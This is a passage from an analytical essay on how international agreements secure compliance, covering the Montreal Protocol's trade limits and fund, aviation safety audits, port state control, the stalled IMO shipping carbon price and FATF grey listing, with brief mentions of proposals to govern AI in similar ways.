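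The OPCW probably made the most difference to weapons that states had already decided to give up. Without inspectors, the United States and Russia would have had less reason to believe each other's figures and might have kept a reserve. Its record against hidden weapons is closer to the biological convention's. It never obtained a complete declaration from Assad, and Britain holds Russia responsible for the 2018 nerve-agent attack, which came a few months after the OPCW certified that Russia had destroyed its declared stockpile. Even in these cases, the OPCW had laboratories and investigators, which the biological convention lacks, and they could establish what had happened and, in Syria, who had done it.

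Checks on biological weapons may work better at the supplier than at the laboratory. In *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*, Berman (2026) proposes requiring companies that sell made-to-order DNA to screen both the sequence and the customer. She would prefer a binding international agreement, but suggests that the United States, the European Union and China could start by making access to their markets and research funds depend on screening. Companies abroad that did not screen would then face exclusion, much as American chemical exporters did in 1997. Berman acknowledges that screening orders would miss DNA that laboratories make themselves, which small machines now allow them to do.

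## The Montreal Protocol: trade limits and payments that brought states in

States adopted the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer in September 1987. It relied much more on trade limits than the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose limits put only about 1% of American chemical exports at risk, and it later added payments to poorer members. Writers on treaties cite it more than any other treaty as proof that a treaty can make joining worthwhile. It has no inspectors, and a small secretariat in Nairobi collects the figures that governments report about themselves.

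### Why countries could free ride

The ozone layer, high in the atmosphere, absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. In 1974 two chemists, Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina, warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which industry used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, were drifting up to it and releasing chlorine, which destroys ozone. With less ozone, more ultraviolet light reaches the ground and causes skin cancer and cataracts. Some CFCs last for a century or more, and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, points out that a given emission does the same damage wherever it escapes. Each country therefore benefits from everyone's cuts but pays for its own.

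Cuts in one country can also cause increases in another, a problem economists call leakage. If some countries close their CFC plants, producers elsewhere can expand and take their customers. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, while European governments, worried about jobs and exports, did little. *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein, 2007) describes how Europe then overtook the United States as the main source of CFC emissions.

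The 1987 agreement required industrialised countries to halve their CFC use by 1998, a compromise between the 95% cut that the United States wanted and the freeze that the European Community offered. It could take effect only after at least eleven states, together accounting for two-thirds of the world's 1986 consumption, had ratified it. Enough states did so for it to enter into force on 1 January 1989.

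### Trade with outsiders

The treaty limits consumption as well as production, and defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports. A country that makes 100 tonnes, imports 20 and exports 50 consumes 70. A country therefore cannot meet its consumption limit by closing a factory and buying the same chemicals abroad.

Article 4 covers trade with non-parties. The Ozone Secretariat's *Article 4* gives the current text, which has several parts:

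- Parties had to ban imports of the first group of controlled chemicals from non-parties from 1990, and exports to them from 1993. Later groups have their own dates.
- They also had to draw up a list of products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners, and stop importing these from non-parties.
- They must discourage exports of the technology for making or using the chemicals, and may not offer new subsidies or insurance for exporting plants that would help non-parties make them.
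- A non-party can escape the trade bans if it submits data and a meeting of the parties finds that it fully meets the treaty's limits.

The parties also considered banning products made with CFCs but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with a CFC solvent. Experts concluded that the ban was impractical, and the parties never adopted it.

For trade purposes, a state counts as a non-party for any chemical whose controls it has not accepted. A government that joined in 1989 therefore still has a reason to accept controls on chemicals that the parties add later.

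### Extra time and payments

During the negotiations, India and China objected that countries with less than a quarter of the world's people had used more than 90% of its CFCs. Article 5 gave developing countries ten extra years to comply if they consumed less than 0.3 kg per person a year. India and China had about 1.9 billion people between them, so this limit would have let them consume up to 570,000 tonnes a year, roughly half of what the whole world consumed in 1986. Neither country joined at first. If they had stayed out and built their own CFC industries, they could have undone much of what the treaty's members achieved.

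In London in 1990, the parties created the Multilateral Fund to pay developing countries' "agreed incremental costs", meaning the extra expense of doing without the controlled chemicals. If a refrigerator factory must spend $5 million on new equipment but will save $1 million on materials, for example, its incremental cost is $4 million. Rich countries contribute according to the scale that sets their United Nations dues. A committee of seven developing and seven industrialised countries approves the spending, and neither group can outvote the other. The first three-year budget was $160 million, with another $80 million available if China and India joined.

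Barrett (2009), in *Negotiating the Next Climate Change Treaty*, explains how the payments and trade limits support each other. The Fund covers developing countries' extra costs, so they are no worse off inside the treaty than if it did not bind them. The trade limits then make staying outside worse than joining. The payments also make the trade limits easier to defend, since nobody is forcing a poor country to pay for a problem that rich countries caused.

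### Targets that can tighten

The parties can vote to speed up the phase-out of a chemical they already control. This change, called an adjustment, needs a two-thirds majority that includes a majority of developing countries and a majority of industrialised ones, and it binds every party, including those that voted against it. Controlling a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it.

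Before tightening a limit, the parties consult the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel, whose members come from the affected industries, standards bodies and regulators. The panel examines each use of a chemical and reports whether a workable substitute exists. Its advice also encourages research, because a company that finds a substitute can expect the parties to phase out the older product. In 1990 the parties turned the 50% cut into a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the deadline for industrialised countries to 1996. By 1998 they had adjusted and amended the treaty seven times.

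### From free riding to coordination

The economist Scott Barrett argues in *Environment and Statecraft* that the treaty's trade limits turned free riding into a coordination problem with the kind of tipping point described earlier. Once countries that made up most of the market had joined, a country that stayed out lost both customers and suppliers.

The threat of trade restrictions works only if outsiders believe it. Barrett thinks they did because of leakage, the shift of production to countries outside the treaty. Suppose the members close plants that made 100 tonnes of CFCs, and an outsider starts making 60 tonnes to sell to them. The members have lost the business and cut production by only 40 tonnes overall. Refusing the imports protects both the ozone layer and their own companies, so they have good reason to carry out the threat. A threat to ban all trade with the outsider would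 be harder to believe, because members would lose many goods that have nothing to do with ozone. The restrictions were also practical because they applied to goods that customs officers could recognise, such as refrigerators, and not to goods such as circuit boards, where officers couldn't tell whether the factory had used CFCs for cleaning.

Barrett reports that the parties never had to impose the trade restrictions, and takes this as a sign that the threat of them was strong. But it could also mean that few governments wanted to stay out of the treaty to begin with. The states that joined late are better evidence of how much the threat contributed.

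### What moved the late joiners

South Korea joined in February 1992. It exported refrigerators, cars and electronics to countries that were already parties, and the ban on products containing CFCs was about to take effect. It did not depend on the Fund's money, so trade is the most plausible reason it joined.

Taiwan's case better isolates the effect of the trade restrictions. Taiwan cannot join United Nations treaties and receives nothing from the Fund, but it applied the treaty's controls to avoid the trade restrictions on non-parties. Concern for its reputation may also have played a part.

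China joined in June 1991 and India in June 1992. Both had demanded money and access to substitute technology, and joined only after the London meeting promised help. Ozone loss was also less urgent for them, because the skin cancer it causes mainly affects people with light skin. In 1999 the Fund agreed to pay China $150 million and India $82 million to close their CFC plants, in yearly instalments that depended on verified cuts.

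Payments seem to have mattered most to India, which exported fewer goods containing CFCs than South Korea did. China had reason to care about both payments and trade limits. But the Fund and the main trade bans arrived within about three years of each other, so we cannot tell from the dates how India or China would have responded to only one of them.

### Cheap substitutes and willing producers

Sunstein instead attributes the treaty's success to how much its most important member had to gain. He cites figures from Barrett's book, which come from the US Environmental Protection Agency's late-1980s estimates of what would happen under different policies.

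| | No controls | United States acts alone | Montreal Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone loss by 2050 | 15.7% | 10.4% | 1.9% |
| Ozone loss by 2100 | 50% | 49% | 1.2% |
| Benefits to the United States (billions of 1985 dollars) | – | 1,373 | 3,575 |
| Costs to the United States (billions of 1985 dollars) | – | 21 | 21 |

On these figures, the United States would have gained about 65 times what it spent even if no other country had acted, so its government did not need a trade threat to join. The figures rest on projections of skin cancer deaths as far ahead as 2165, and the agency may have wanted the treaty to look attractive, but Sunstein's argument requires only that officials believed the estimates.

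The producers changed their minds as well. DuPont, the world's largest maker of CFCs and an American company, had dismissed the danger in the 1970s as speculation. In 1986 it supported an international limit, after progress on substitutes and the discovery of the ozone hole over Antarctica. Imperial Chemical Industries, which had influenced Britain's early opposition, later saw a market in substitutes too. Rabe (2026) adds that some American companies were already patenting the next generation of chemicals and expected the treaty's trade limits and subsidies to spread them around the world. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* lists available substitutes and favourable costs among the things that made the problem easier than it looked.

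Sunstein also cites James Murdoch and Todd Sandler, who found that many countries cut their CFC emissions before the treaty took effect and by more than it required. Downs and colleagues would see this as a sign that the treaty required little beyond what states would have done anyway. Sunstein cautions, however, that some governments may have cut early because they knew binding limits were coming.

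The table also shows that American action alone would have reduced the loss of ozone by only one percentage point by 2100, because other countries' emissions would have kept growing. DuPont warned that membership had to be broad, or production would move to countries outside the treaty. Cheap substitutes and large health benefits explain why rich countries led, but they do less to explain why China, India and South Korea followed so soon. Because joining cost little, modest payments and trade threats could be enough to bring them in.

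The Kyoto Protocol on climate change had neither advantage. Prominent American analyses estimated that its costs to the United States would far exceed its benefits. Its limits ran for five years, exempted developing countries, and covered emissions within a country's borders but not those from making the goods it imported. Barrett doubts that trade restrictions would have made it work, because customs officers would have to know how much carbon each factory had released in making a product, and that amount can differ greatly between two identical products. He cites a 2007 estimate that the Montreal Protocol had already cut greenhouse gases by four times as much as Kyoto aimed to, because CFCs also warm the planet.

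### Russia misses its deadline

The Montreal Protocol's procedure for non-compliance starts with help. A party that expects to miss a target can report itself, and other parties or the secretariat can raise a case. An Implementation Committee of ten parties then works out a plan with that party's government. The full meeting of the parties can offer assistance, issue a caution or suspend some of the party's rights under the treaty, including its right to trade as a member.

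Russia tested this procedure in 1995, when it warned, together with Belarus, Ukraine, Bulgaria and Poland, that it could not stop making or using CFCs by the deadline of January 1996. As an industrialised country, Russia could not draw on the Multilateral Fund. The parties supported aid from the Global Environment Facility, which funds environmental projects, but tied it to a phase-out plan and regular data on Russia's progress. They also barred Russia from exporting the chemicals to most countries outside the former Soviet Union. Russia objected to this restriction but kept negotiating and supplied more information. Donors later paid for a World Bank programme to close Russia's CFC plants, and production ended in December 2000, almost five years late.

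Chayes and Chayes could cite Russia's breach as one that came from economic collapse and ended with outside help. But Russia also had reason to cooperate because it wanted the aid, which was conditional, and export limits kept its factories from selling freely abroad.

### The unexplained CFC-11

The protocol required every party to stop producing CFC-11, a gas used to make insulating foam, by 2010. In May 2018 scientists led by Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration reported that its concentration in the air had been falling about half as fast since 2012 as before. Old foam and refrigerators still leak the gas, but those leaks should have been shrinking. The scientists estimated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or a quarter, and concluded that somebody was probably making CFC-11 again. Measurements in Hawaii suggested that the new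 emissions came from eastern Asia.

The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, then contacted Chinese foam makers. Eighteen companies in ten provinces admitted to using CFC-11, which was cheaper than the legal alternatives. In 2019 a study by Matthew Rigby and colleagues confirmed that China was a source. They took measurements on South Korea's Jeju Island and the Japanese island of Hateruma, and used models of the wind to work out where the polluted air had come from. They found that eastern China emitted about 7,000 tonnes a year more in 2014–17 than in 2008–12, mainly from Shandong and Hebei. This accounted for at least 40% of the global increase.

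China inspected factories, shut down illegal production and prosecuted some of those responsible. By 2019 emissions from eastern China had fallen back to about their earlier level. The parties asked for more information but never formally found China in non-compliance. Publicity was probably enough because the savings went to foam makers and illegal producers, whom the Chinese government had little reason to protect. A government that had ordered the production itself might have responded differently.

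The treaty's reporting system and the checks attached to the Fund's payments had both missed the illegal production. Scientists detected it from stations downwind of China, but much of the world has no stations nearby, and nobody has fully traced the rest of the increase.

### The treaty in 2026

The Montreal Protocol has 198 parties, including every member state of the United Nations. They have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat. In a speech to the parties, reproduced in EIN Presswire's *Protecting the ozone layer for people, nature and climate stability*, the UN Environment Programme said it expected ozone to return to its pre-1980 state by mid-century in most of the world and around 2066 over Antarctica. It also estimated that by 2030 the treaty would be preventing about two million cases of skin cancer a year.

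In 2016 the parties adopted the Kigali Amendment, which extended the treaty to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), the chemicals that replaced CFCs in many cooling systems. HFCs do not harm the ozone layer, but they are powerful greenhouse gases. By November 2026, 176 parties had ratified the amendment, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda*. Its ban on HFC trade with non-parties starts in 2033, so most states accepted the limits years before they could lose any trade, though they knew the ban was coming. The Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that almost all parties met their first targets and that world production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023.

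Paying for the next cuts has become harder. The expert panel estimated that developing countries would need between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion from the Fund for 2027–29, allAfrica reports. In November 2026 the parties agreed on $695 million, a little over half the lower figure. Only $360 million of that was new money. They had provided a record $965 million for the previous three years, according to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026). The secretariat describes the new package as adequate.

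Air samples also indicate more HFC-23 than countries' reports can account for. HFC-23 is a very potent greenhouse gas that forms as a by-product of making a common refrigerant. At the November meeting, the parties asked for more scientific analysis and encouraged countries to share data voluntarily. They also discussed new monitoring stations, particularly in the Global South, but could not agree on how host countries would run them.

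## Aviation and shipping: safety rules enforced through access to airports and ports

Members of the Montreal Protocol could refuse refrigerators from countries outside the treaty. Countries can likewise refuse entry to foreign aircraft and ships, and two United Nations agencies rely on that power to enforce their safety rules. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) sets the rules for international flights, and the International Maritime Organization (IMO) sets them for ships. Neither has inspectors who can ground an aircraft or detain a ship. Each state licenses its own airlines and ships, and other states decide whether to let them in.

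### The Chicago Convention

Delegates from more than fifty countries drew up the Convention on International Civil Aviation in Chicago in late 1944, and 193 states now belong to it. Under the convention, each state controls the airspace above its territory, so an airline needs a foreign government's permission to run a scheduled service in that country's airspace.

Under Article 33 of the Chicago Convention (reproduced in the Philippine Judiciary E-Library), the state that registers an aircraft certifies that it is fit to fly and licenses its crew. Other parties must recognise those certificates and licences, but only if the requirements behind them are at least as strict as ICAO's minimum standards. This spares an airline flying to forty countries from forty sets of inspections. If the requirements are weaker, other states no longer have to recognise the documents and may turn the aircraft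 away.

ICAO's Council, a body of states elected by the full membership, adopts these standards by a two-thirds vote. A state that finds a standard impracticable, or prefers its own rule, can depart from it, but Article 38 requires the state to tell ICAO at once how its practice differs. The Council must then inform every other state. The Council must also report any breach of the convention to the other parties and, if the state responsible does nothing within a reasonable time, to the Assembly of all member states (FCDO, 1953).

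For decades ICAO had little to report because it relied on states' own accounts of how they applied its standards. A government could copy the standards into its law, report no differences from them, and still employ hardly anyone to supervise its airlines.

### Auditing the regulators

In 1999 ICAO began regular, mandatory audits of its members, replacing a voluntary programme whose results were confidential. The auditors visit a country's aviation authority under an agreement with its government. They check whether the authority has the legal power to ground an airline, whether it employs enough qualified inspectors, and whether it examined its airlines before licensing them. This is a form of jurisdictional certification, in which an international agency judges whether a state regulates its companies adequately and does not inspect the companies itself.

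The auditors ask a long list of questions and score the state by the share it answers satisfactorily. The world average has been around 70% in recent years, so a state can score well below 100% and still keep its access to foreign airports. ICAO issues a stronger warning, called a significant safety concern, when an authority lets airlines fly without meeting the minimum standards. If the state does not fix the problem quickly, ICAO puts a red flag beside its name on a public website.

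The red flag carries no penalty, so it matters only if governments with valuable markets act on it. When ICAO flagged Russia in 2022 over leased foreign aircraft that Russia had put on its own register, Russia had little access left to lose in the European Union and the United States, which had already closed their airspace to Russian airlines because of the war in Ukraine.

### American and European ratings

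The United States began rating other countries' aviation authorities in 1992, after several accidents, including the 1990 crash of a Colombian airliner near New York that killed 73 people. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, measures each authority against ICAO's standards. Airlines from a country that meets the standards (Category 1) may apply for new routes to the United States. Airlines from a country that does not (Category 2) may keep their existing routes, under closer inspection, but cannot add any. American airlines also cannot sell seats on a Category 2 country's airlines under their own flight numbers, a practice called code-sharing.

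The European Union has published a list of banned airlines since 2006. Its officials decide which airlines to ban using ICAO's audits and spot checks on foreign aircraft at European airports. They can ban a single airline or every airline that a country licenses. In June 2025 the list had 169 airlines, 142 of them from 17 countries whose authorities the EU considered inadequate.

Both systems can punish a careful airline for its government's failings. This is hard on the airline, but it gives the airline a reason to lobby for a better regulator at home, which ICAO cannot easily do from outside the country. A more serious objection is that the governments making these judgements have airlines of their own, which may profit when a foreign competitor loses a route. The common standards limit this danger because a government that excludes an airline must cite a rule that the airline's own country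 accepted. But governments can still judge the same country differently. In December 2015 the United States downgraded Thailand, and nine days later the EU decided not to ban any Thai airline.

Financial blacklists put pressure on governments in a similar way. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes letting states import advanced AI chips only if an international agency has certified their regulation.

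### Thailand, 2015–2025

Thailand had held the US FAA's Category 1 safety rating since 1997, according to CAPA's *Thailand regains Category 1 safety rating from US FAA* (2025). ICAO audited the country in January 2015 and found that its civil aviation department had licensed airlines without examining them properly. The department had too few qualified inspectors, and The Thaiger's *Thailand aviation upgraded to category 1, opening US flights* adds that Thai law on the regulator's authority had gaps.

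Other Asian governments reacted before ICAO had posted its red flag. From late March, Japan and South Korea stopped approving new flights by Thai airlines, which had to cancel charter flights booked for the April holidays. Existing scheduled flights continued, so airlines trying to expand suffered most. NokScoot, a new low-cost airline with long-range aircraft, had planned to fly to Japan in 2015 but did not start flights to Tokyo until 2018.

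ICAO red-flagged Thailand in June 2015, and the FAA downgraded it to Category 2 on 1 December. Reuters' *US reinstates Thailand's top aviation safety rating* (2025) explains that Thai airlines could then not start or expand services to the United States, even as code-share partners. The direct loss was small, because Thai Airways had ended its last American route, to Los Angeles, five weeks earlier. But The Pattaya News' *Thailands Aviation Safety Rating Upgraded to Category 1 by FAA* (2025) notes that some other countries, including South Korea, align their own decisions with the American rating. An airline can therefore lose routes to those countries after a downgrade too.

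In October 2015 the Thai government replaced the department with a new regulator, the Civil Aviation Authority of Thailand (CAAT), which could pay inspectors more than the ordinary civil service could. With help from British experts, CAAT examined the country's international airlines again from the beginning. In September 2017 it suspended international flights by airlines that had not yet passed, and ICAO removed the red flag the following month.

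Thailand took much longer to regain its American rating. The FAA began a new assessment in November 2024 and, according to CAAT, identified 36 problems. CAAT revised its regulations and passed a final assessment in March 2025, and the FAA restored Category 1 that April.

Thailand seems to have moved faster where it had more to lose. It had the red flag, which threatened growth in busy Asian markets, lifted in a little over two years. The American rating lasted more than nine years, but it had little effect on Thai airlines because they no longer flew to the United States. Mexico, whose airlines depend heavily on American routes, lost Category 1 in May 2021 and regained it in September 2023. The comparison is rough because the pandemic and the insolvency of Thai Airways also gave Thailand reasons to wait.

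United Airlines stopped flying to Bangkok before the 2015 audit, and a Category 2 rating does not stop American airlines from flying to the country concerned. United's return in October 2025, after more than eleven years, is therefore weak evidence of how much the downgrade harmed Thailand, although CAAT (2025) presents it as a sign of renewed confidence in Thai safety.

### Flags of convenience

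A ship is subject to the laws of the country whose flag it flies, and its owner can choose among many flags. Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands run registries that welcome foreign owners and tax them lightly. People in the industry call these flags of convenience. The three countries together register more than 40% of the world's shipping tonnage, though few of the owners live there.

Under the IMO's safety and pollution treaties, the flag state certifies that a ship complies. A registry earns fees from each ship, so a strict registry risks losing customers to laxer ones. Some open registries, such as those of Liberia and the Marshall Islands, still have good records in European ports. But a shipowner who wants to avoid repairs can usually find a flag state that will not insist on them.

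### Inspection in port

In March 1978 the *Amoco Cadiz*, an American-owned tanker flying the Liberian flag, broke up off Brittany and spilled about 220,000 tonnes of oil. European governments decided that they could not leave safety to flag states. In January 1982, fourteen European maritime authorities signed the Paris Memorandum, agreeing to inspect foreign ships in their harbours, a practice called port state control. The memorandum is an understanding between authorities, not a treaty. The signatories already had the right to set conditions for entering their ports, and they agreed to use it in the same way.

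An inspector first looks at the ship's certificates and general condition. If these give clear grounds for doubt, the inspector examines the ship in more detail and can detain it until the owner has repaired any dangerous defects. The owner pays for the repairs and loses money every day the ship is idle. The authorities enter the results in a shared database, so a captain cannot avoid a bad record by sailing to the next country, and they can refuse entry to ships with repeated violations. Before the pandemic, they carried out nearly 18,000 inspections a year, and about 3% to 4% ended in detention. Inspectors choose the riskiest ships more often, so the average ship is probably safer than these figures suggest.

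The agreement also protects strict ports from losing business. If Rotterdam alone detained unsafe ships, some owners would send their cargo through Antwerp. CFC producers worried about losing business in the same way. The Paris authorities reduced this risk by applying the rules together. Port authorities in Asia, Latin America and other regions later made similar agreements.

The main IMO treaties require port states to give the ships of non-parties "no more favourable treatment" than those of parties, so that shipowners cannot escape the rules by registering in a country that has not ratified. An inspector in Hamburg applies the same pollution limits to a ship whether or not its flag state has accepted them. In terms of the joining condition, this removes most of the burden of joining, because a state's ships must meet the standards abroad either way. Ratifying also lets a flag state issue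 certificates that foreign inspectors accept as a starting point. The main safety treaty now covers about 99% of the world's merchant tonnage.

Port inspection has gaps. Inspectors see a ship for a few hours and have to rely on its logbooks for what the crew did at sea. They also see only the ships that call at their ports. Many of the old tankers that carry Russian and Iranian oil in breach of Western sanctions sail between ports without strict inspections.

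### What the agencies add

| | Aviation | Shipping |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the rules | ICAO | IMO |
| Who certifies craft and crews | State of registration | Flag state |
| Who checks from outside | ICAO auditors, the FAA and the EU | Port inspectors |
| What a failure costs | New routes, or all access to a market | Delay and repairs, or refusal of entry |

States could deny access without ICAO or the IMO, as they did before 1944, but the agencies give them common grounds for doing so. An airline or shipowner has one set of standards to meet, and a country that turns an aircraft or ship away can answer a charge of protectionism by citing a rule that nearly every government has accepted. ICAO's audits also supply information that a small country could not collect for itself, and they let Japan learn that Thailand's regulator was failing without having to send its own team to Bangkok.

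Neither agency can make a government use this information. ICAO cannot order the FAA to downgrade a country, and the IMO cannot make a port detain a ship. The arrangement has worked for safety because the countries with the most valuable airports and harbours want safe aircraft and ships near their own cities and coasts. But when the IMO tried to put a price on carbon, a country with equally valuable ports opposed the rule.

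### The carbon price and the vote of October 2025

Ships emit about 3% of the world's greenhouse gases, and in 2023 the IMO's members set a goal of reaching net zero by around 2050. In April 2025 its environment committee approved a draft called the Net-Zero Framework, which would make ships use steadily cleaner fuel and charge those that fell behind. Sixty-three states voted for it. The draft set a looser limit and a stricter one for each year. Mondaq's *IMO Net-Zero Framework* gives the prices as $380 per tonne of carbon dioxide for emissions above the looser limit and $100 for those between the two. A ship that exceeded the stricter limit by 1,000 tonnes and the looser one by 400 would pay 600 × $100 plus 400 × $380, or $212,000. The money would go into a fund, partly to help developing countries switch to cleaner shipping.

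The United States' best chance of avoiding the charge was to stop other countries from adopting it, because staying out would not have been enough. Under the rule on no more favourable treatment, foreign ports could have applied the charge to American ships anyway, and foreign ships carrying American goods would have paid it too.

Beveridge & Diamond's *Net Zero Framework for International Shipping Postponed for One Year* (2025) describes how the American threats grew. In April the United States walked out of the talks and warned of "reciprocal measures" against any charge on its ships. In August four cabinet secretaries rejected the framework as a global carbon tax in their *Joint Statement on Protecting American Consumers and Shipping Industries*. Just before the October meeting, the government threatened countries that supported the framework with restrictions on their ships' access to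 American ports, port fees, visa refusals and sanctions.

On 17 October 2025, Saudi Arabia moved to adjourn the meeting for a year and won by 57 votes to 49 (The Maritime Executive, *IMO Fails to Adopt and Adjourns for One Year the Net-Zero Framework*, 2025). Another 21 states abstained, including Greece and Cyprus, two EU members with large fleets (Riviera, *International community falls short of adopting landmark rules to cut shipping emissions*, 2025). Adjournment needed only a simple majority, while adoption would have needed two-thirds of the parties voting. If the same states had split the same way on adoption, the framework would have received 49 of the 71 votes it needed. This estimate is rough because some IMO members had no vote on adoption.

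Even a two-thirds majority might not have been enough to bring the Net Zero Framework into force. An amendment to the IMO's pollution treaty takes effect automatically after adoption unless objections come from a third of the parties, or from parties with at least half the world's merchant tonnage. A few countries with large ship registries can therefore block a rule that most governments want. Renewable Matter's *United States halted the adoption of the Net Zero Framework* cites an estimate by Lloyd's List, a shipping newspaper, that states with well over half of world tonnage had moved away from the framework since April.

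These registries are easy to threaten. An American port fee on Liberian ships would fall on owners who mostly have no tie to Liberia and could move to another flag within weeks, and Liberia would then lose their registration fees. Such a threat raises C, the net cost of joining. In the earlier example, a state that joins an agreement with 40 members incurs a cost of 6 units and avoids an exclusion cost of 8, for a gain of 2. If a powerful outsider threatens to take 3 units from each state that joins, the gain becomes a loss of 1.

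### What has happened in 2026

American pressure does not explain every vote. The oil producers had their own reasons to oppose a price on carbon, and some other governments worried about the cost of clean fuel. Support also recovered somewhat. At the committee's spring 2026 meeting, 55 countries spoke for the framework and 51 for reopening or weakening it, according to DatamarNews' *IMO Net Zero Framework survives assault but adoption remains uncertain*. The United States had asked the IMO in March to drop the framework altogether. However, countries take less risk in speaking for a proposal than in voting to adopt it.

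The threats became more specific during the year. In April Laura DiBella, chair of the Federal Maritime Commission, the US agency that regulates ocean trade, joined the US delegation. *FMC Chair Joins U.S. Opposition to IMO Carbon Plan With Warning* (Schuler, 2026) reports that the commission pointed to its legal power to fine foreign ships and, in some cases, bar them from American ports. In November DiBella estimated that the framework would cost shipping between $53 billion and $265 billion a year, and called for voluntary compliance and no IMO fund, according to Ship & Bunker's *US Says IMO Net-Zero Framework "Cannot Be Adopted, Will Never Be Enforced"* (2026). In early December she said she had warned major flag states of consequences worth "billions of dollars" if they backed the original plan, according to MarineLink's *US Threatens Shipping Sanctions Over Global Carbon Tax Proposal*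 (2026). cash.ch's *Kein verschärftes Klimaschutz-Regelwerk für die Schifffahrt* reports that an environmental campaigner who followed the talks counted Panama and Liberia among the opponents.

IMO members called off a plan to reconvene the adjourned session on 4 December 2026. Secretary-General Arsenio Dominguez defended the decision not to force a vote. He argued that a divided membership would find it harder to agree on the guidelines and verification that the rules would need (Gao, 2026, *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*). He has a point, since ports have to enforce whatever the IMO adopts. But a preference for unity gives more influence to any government willing to hold out.

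Members instead approved a three-page outline for a new legal text. According to Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026), the text would replace the two limits with a single one that splits in two at an unspecified later date. Shipping companies that missed their targets could invest in clean shipping projects instead of paying into the fund, and might earn a return on the money. A delegate told Carbon Brief that most of this investment would probably go to profitable projects, leaving small island states until last. Negotiations resume in April 2027, and ships would not have to comply before 2030.

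The United States has so far blocked an emissions rule at the IMO that most of the states speaking in May wanted, using the same kind of power that makes ICAO's audits matter. The EU and Britain have that power too. They already have similar emissions rules of their own, which German shipowners say put them at a disadvantage. If the IMO cannot agree, Europe can go on setting conditions for its own ports. But shipowners could then pay extra for clean fuel to satisfy one port and get no credit for it at the next, according to WSOC-TV's *Countries again delay decision on global fee for shipping emissions*.

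## The Financial Action Task Force: influence without a treaty

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) publicly lists states with weak controls against money laundering, the disguising of criminal profits as honest income. ICAO similarly red-flags states with weak aviation regulators, but its red flags rest on a treaty. FATF has no founding treaty, and its rules are only recommendations. About 200 states and territories have still committed to them, which makes FATF a good test of whether an international body needs a treaty.

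### From summit declaration to permanent body

The leaders of the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, created FATF at their Paris summit in July 1989 because drug traffickers were moving their profits through ordinary banks. According to Oxford International Organizations' *Financial Action Task Force Mandate (2012-2020)* (2015), the founding text was a very short paragraph in the summit's economic declaration. The 16 original members were the G7 countries, the European Commission and eight others, including the banking centres Switzerland and Luxembourg.

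FATF's *Financial Action Task Force 30 Years* (2019) describes how the members agreed on 40 recommendations within a year. In 1991 France, Sweden and Britain volunteered for the first peer evaluations. By 1993 nearly every member had made it a crime to launder drug money.

FATF has 40 members, including every major financial centre, according to Trager (2026), who proposes copying the model for AI. Most other countries belong to one of nine regional bodies that apply the same standards. Governments gave FATF only temporary mandates until 2019, when they made it permanent. Members make a political rather than legal commitment to follow FATF's recommendations and undergo evaluation, and they decide by consensus.

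FATF can write rules quickly. In October 2001, within weeks of the 11 September attacks, it adopted eight special recommendations against terrorist financing, and it later added a ninth, as FATF's *20 years* recounts. A UN convention on the same subject had been open for signature since January 2000 but did not enter into force until April 2002. FATF's informality explains only part of this speed. The UN Security Council had already ordered every state to make terrorist financing a crime on 28 September 2001, and both bodies could act quickly because the governments whose support they needed agreed.

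### How a listing works

1. FATF sets the standards. States should make money laundering and terrorist financing crimes, for example, and require banks to identify their customers and report suspicious transactions.
2. Experts from other governments evaluate each country about once a decade and visit it. Since 2013 they have rated how well the system works in practice as well as what the law says.
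3. If the evaluation reveals serious weaknesses, FATF can put the country on its grey list. The government agrees to an action plan with deadlines. The black list is for the worst cases and currently contains Iran, North Korea and Myanmar.
4. National regulators pass the lists on to their banks.
5. Banks may examine payments to and from a listed country more closely, charge more for them, or stop doing business there.
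6. Companies and banks in the listed country lose money or fear that they will, and press their government to act.
7. The government changes its laws and how it enforces them. Evaluators return to check, and FATF removes the country from the list.

FATF does not control the regulators or the banks, and it does not ask banks to apply stricter checks to every customer from a grey-listed country. National Law Review's *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List* (2026) explains that an American bank's duties come from American law, which requires the bank to consider how well a foreign bank's home country regulates money laundering. The Bahamian securities regulator encourages firms to take the grey list into account but acknowledges that FATF does not call for stricter checks (Securities Commission of The Bahamas' *Financial Action Task Force Public Statement on list of Jurisdictions under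 Increased* (2026)).

Banks have their own reasons to be cautious. Trager points out that a bank that mishandles a risky customer may face billions in fines and lose the relationships it needs to process dollar payments. If a small country brings in little business, leaving may be cheaper for a bank than checking every customer there.

### Côte d'Ivoire, 2024–2026

FATF put Côte d'Ivoire on the grey list on 25 October 2024, after finding weaknesses in how the country detected and prevented illicit transactions. allAfrica's *Côte d'Ivoire Exits Fatf Grey List After Financial Reforms* (2026) describes the action plan that followed. The government strengthened bank supervision, made it easier to find out who owns a company, and investigated and prosecuted more cases. In June 2026 FATF judged that the government had substantially completed the plan, and evaluators visited to check that the reforms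 were working. FATF removed the country from the list on 30 October 2026.

Bulgaria, Monaco and the Democratic Republic of the Congo left the list the same day, which reduced it from 22 countries and territories to 18. FATF also warned Vietnam that it would consider further steps if Vietnam did not make tangible improvements by February 2027.

Removal from the grey list is often not permanent. Pakistan left the list in 2015, returned in 2018 and left again in 2022. By June 2016 FATF had removed 46 of the states it had listed since 2010. FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026) lists eight of them again, including Kenya, Kuwait and Vietnam. This does not necessarily mean they undid their reforms, because FATF has become more demanding since it began rating results as well as laws.

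### Do listed states change their laws?

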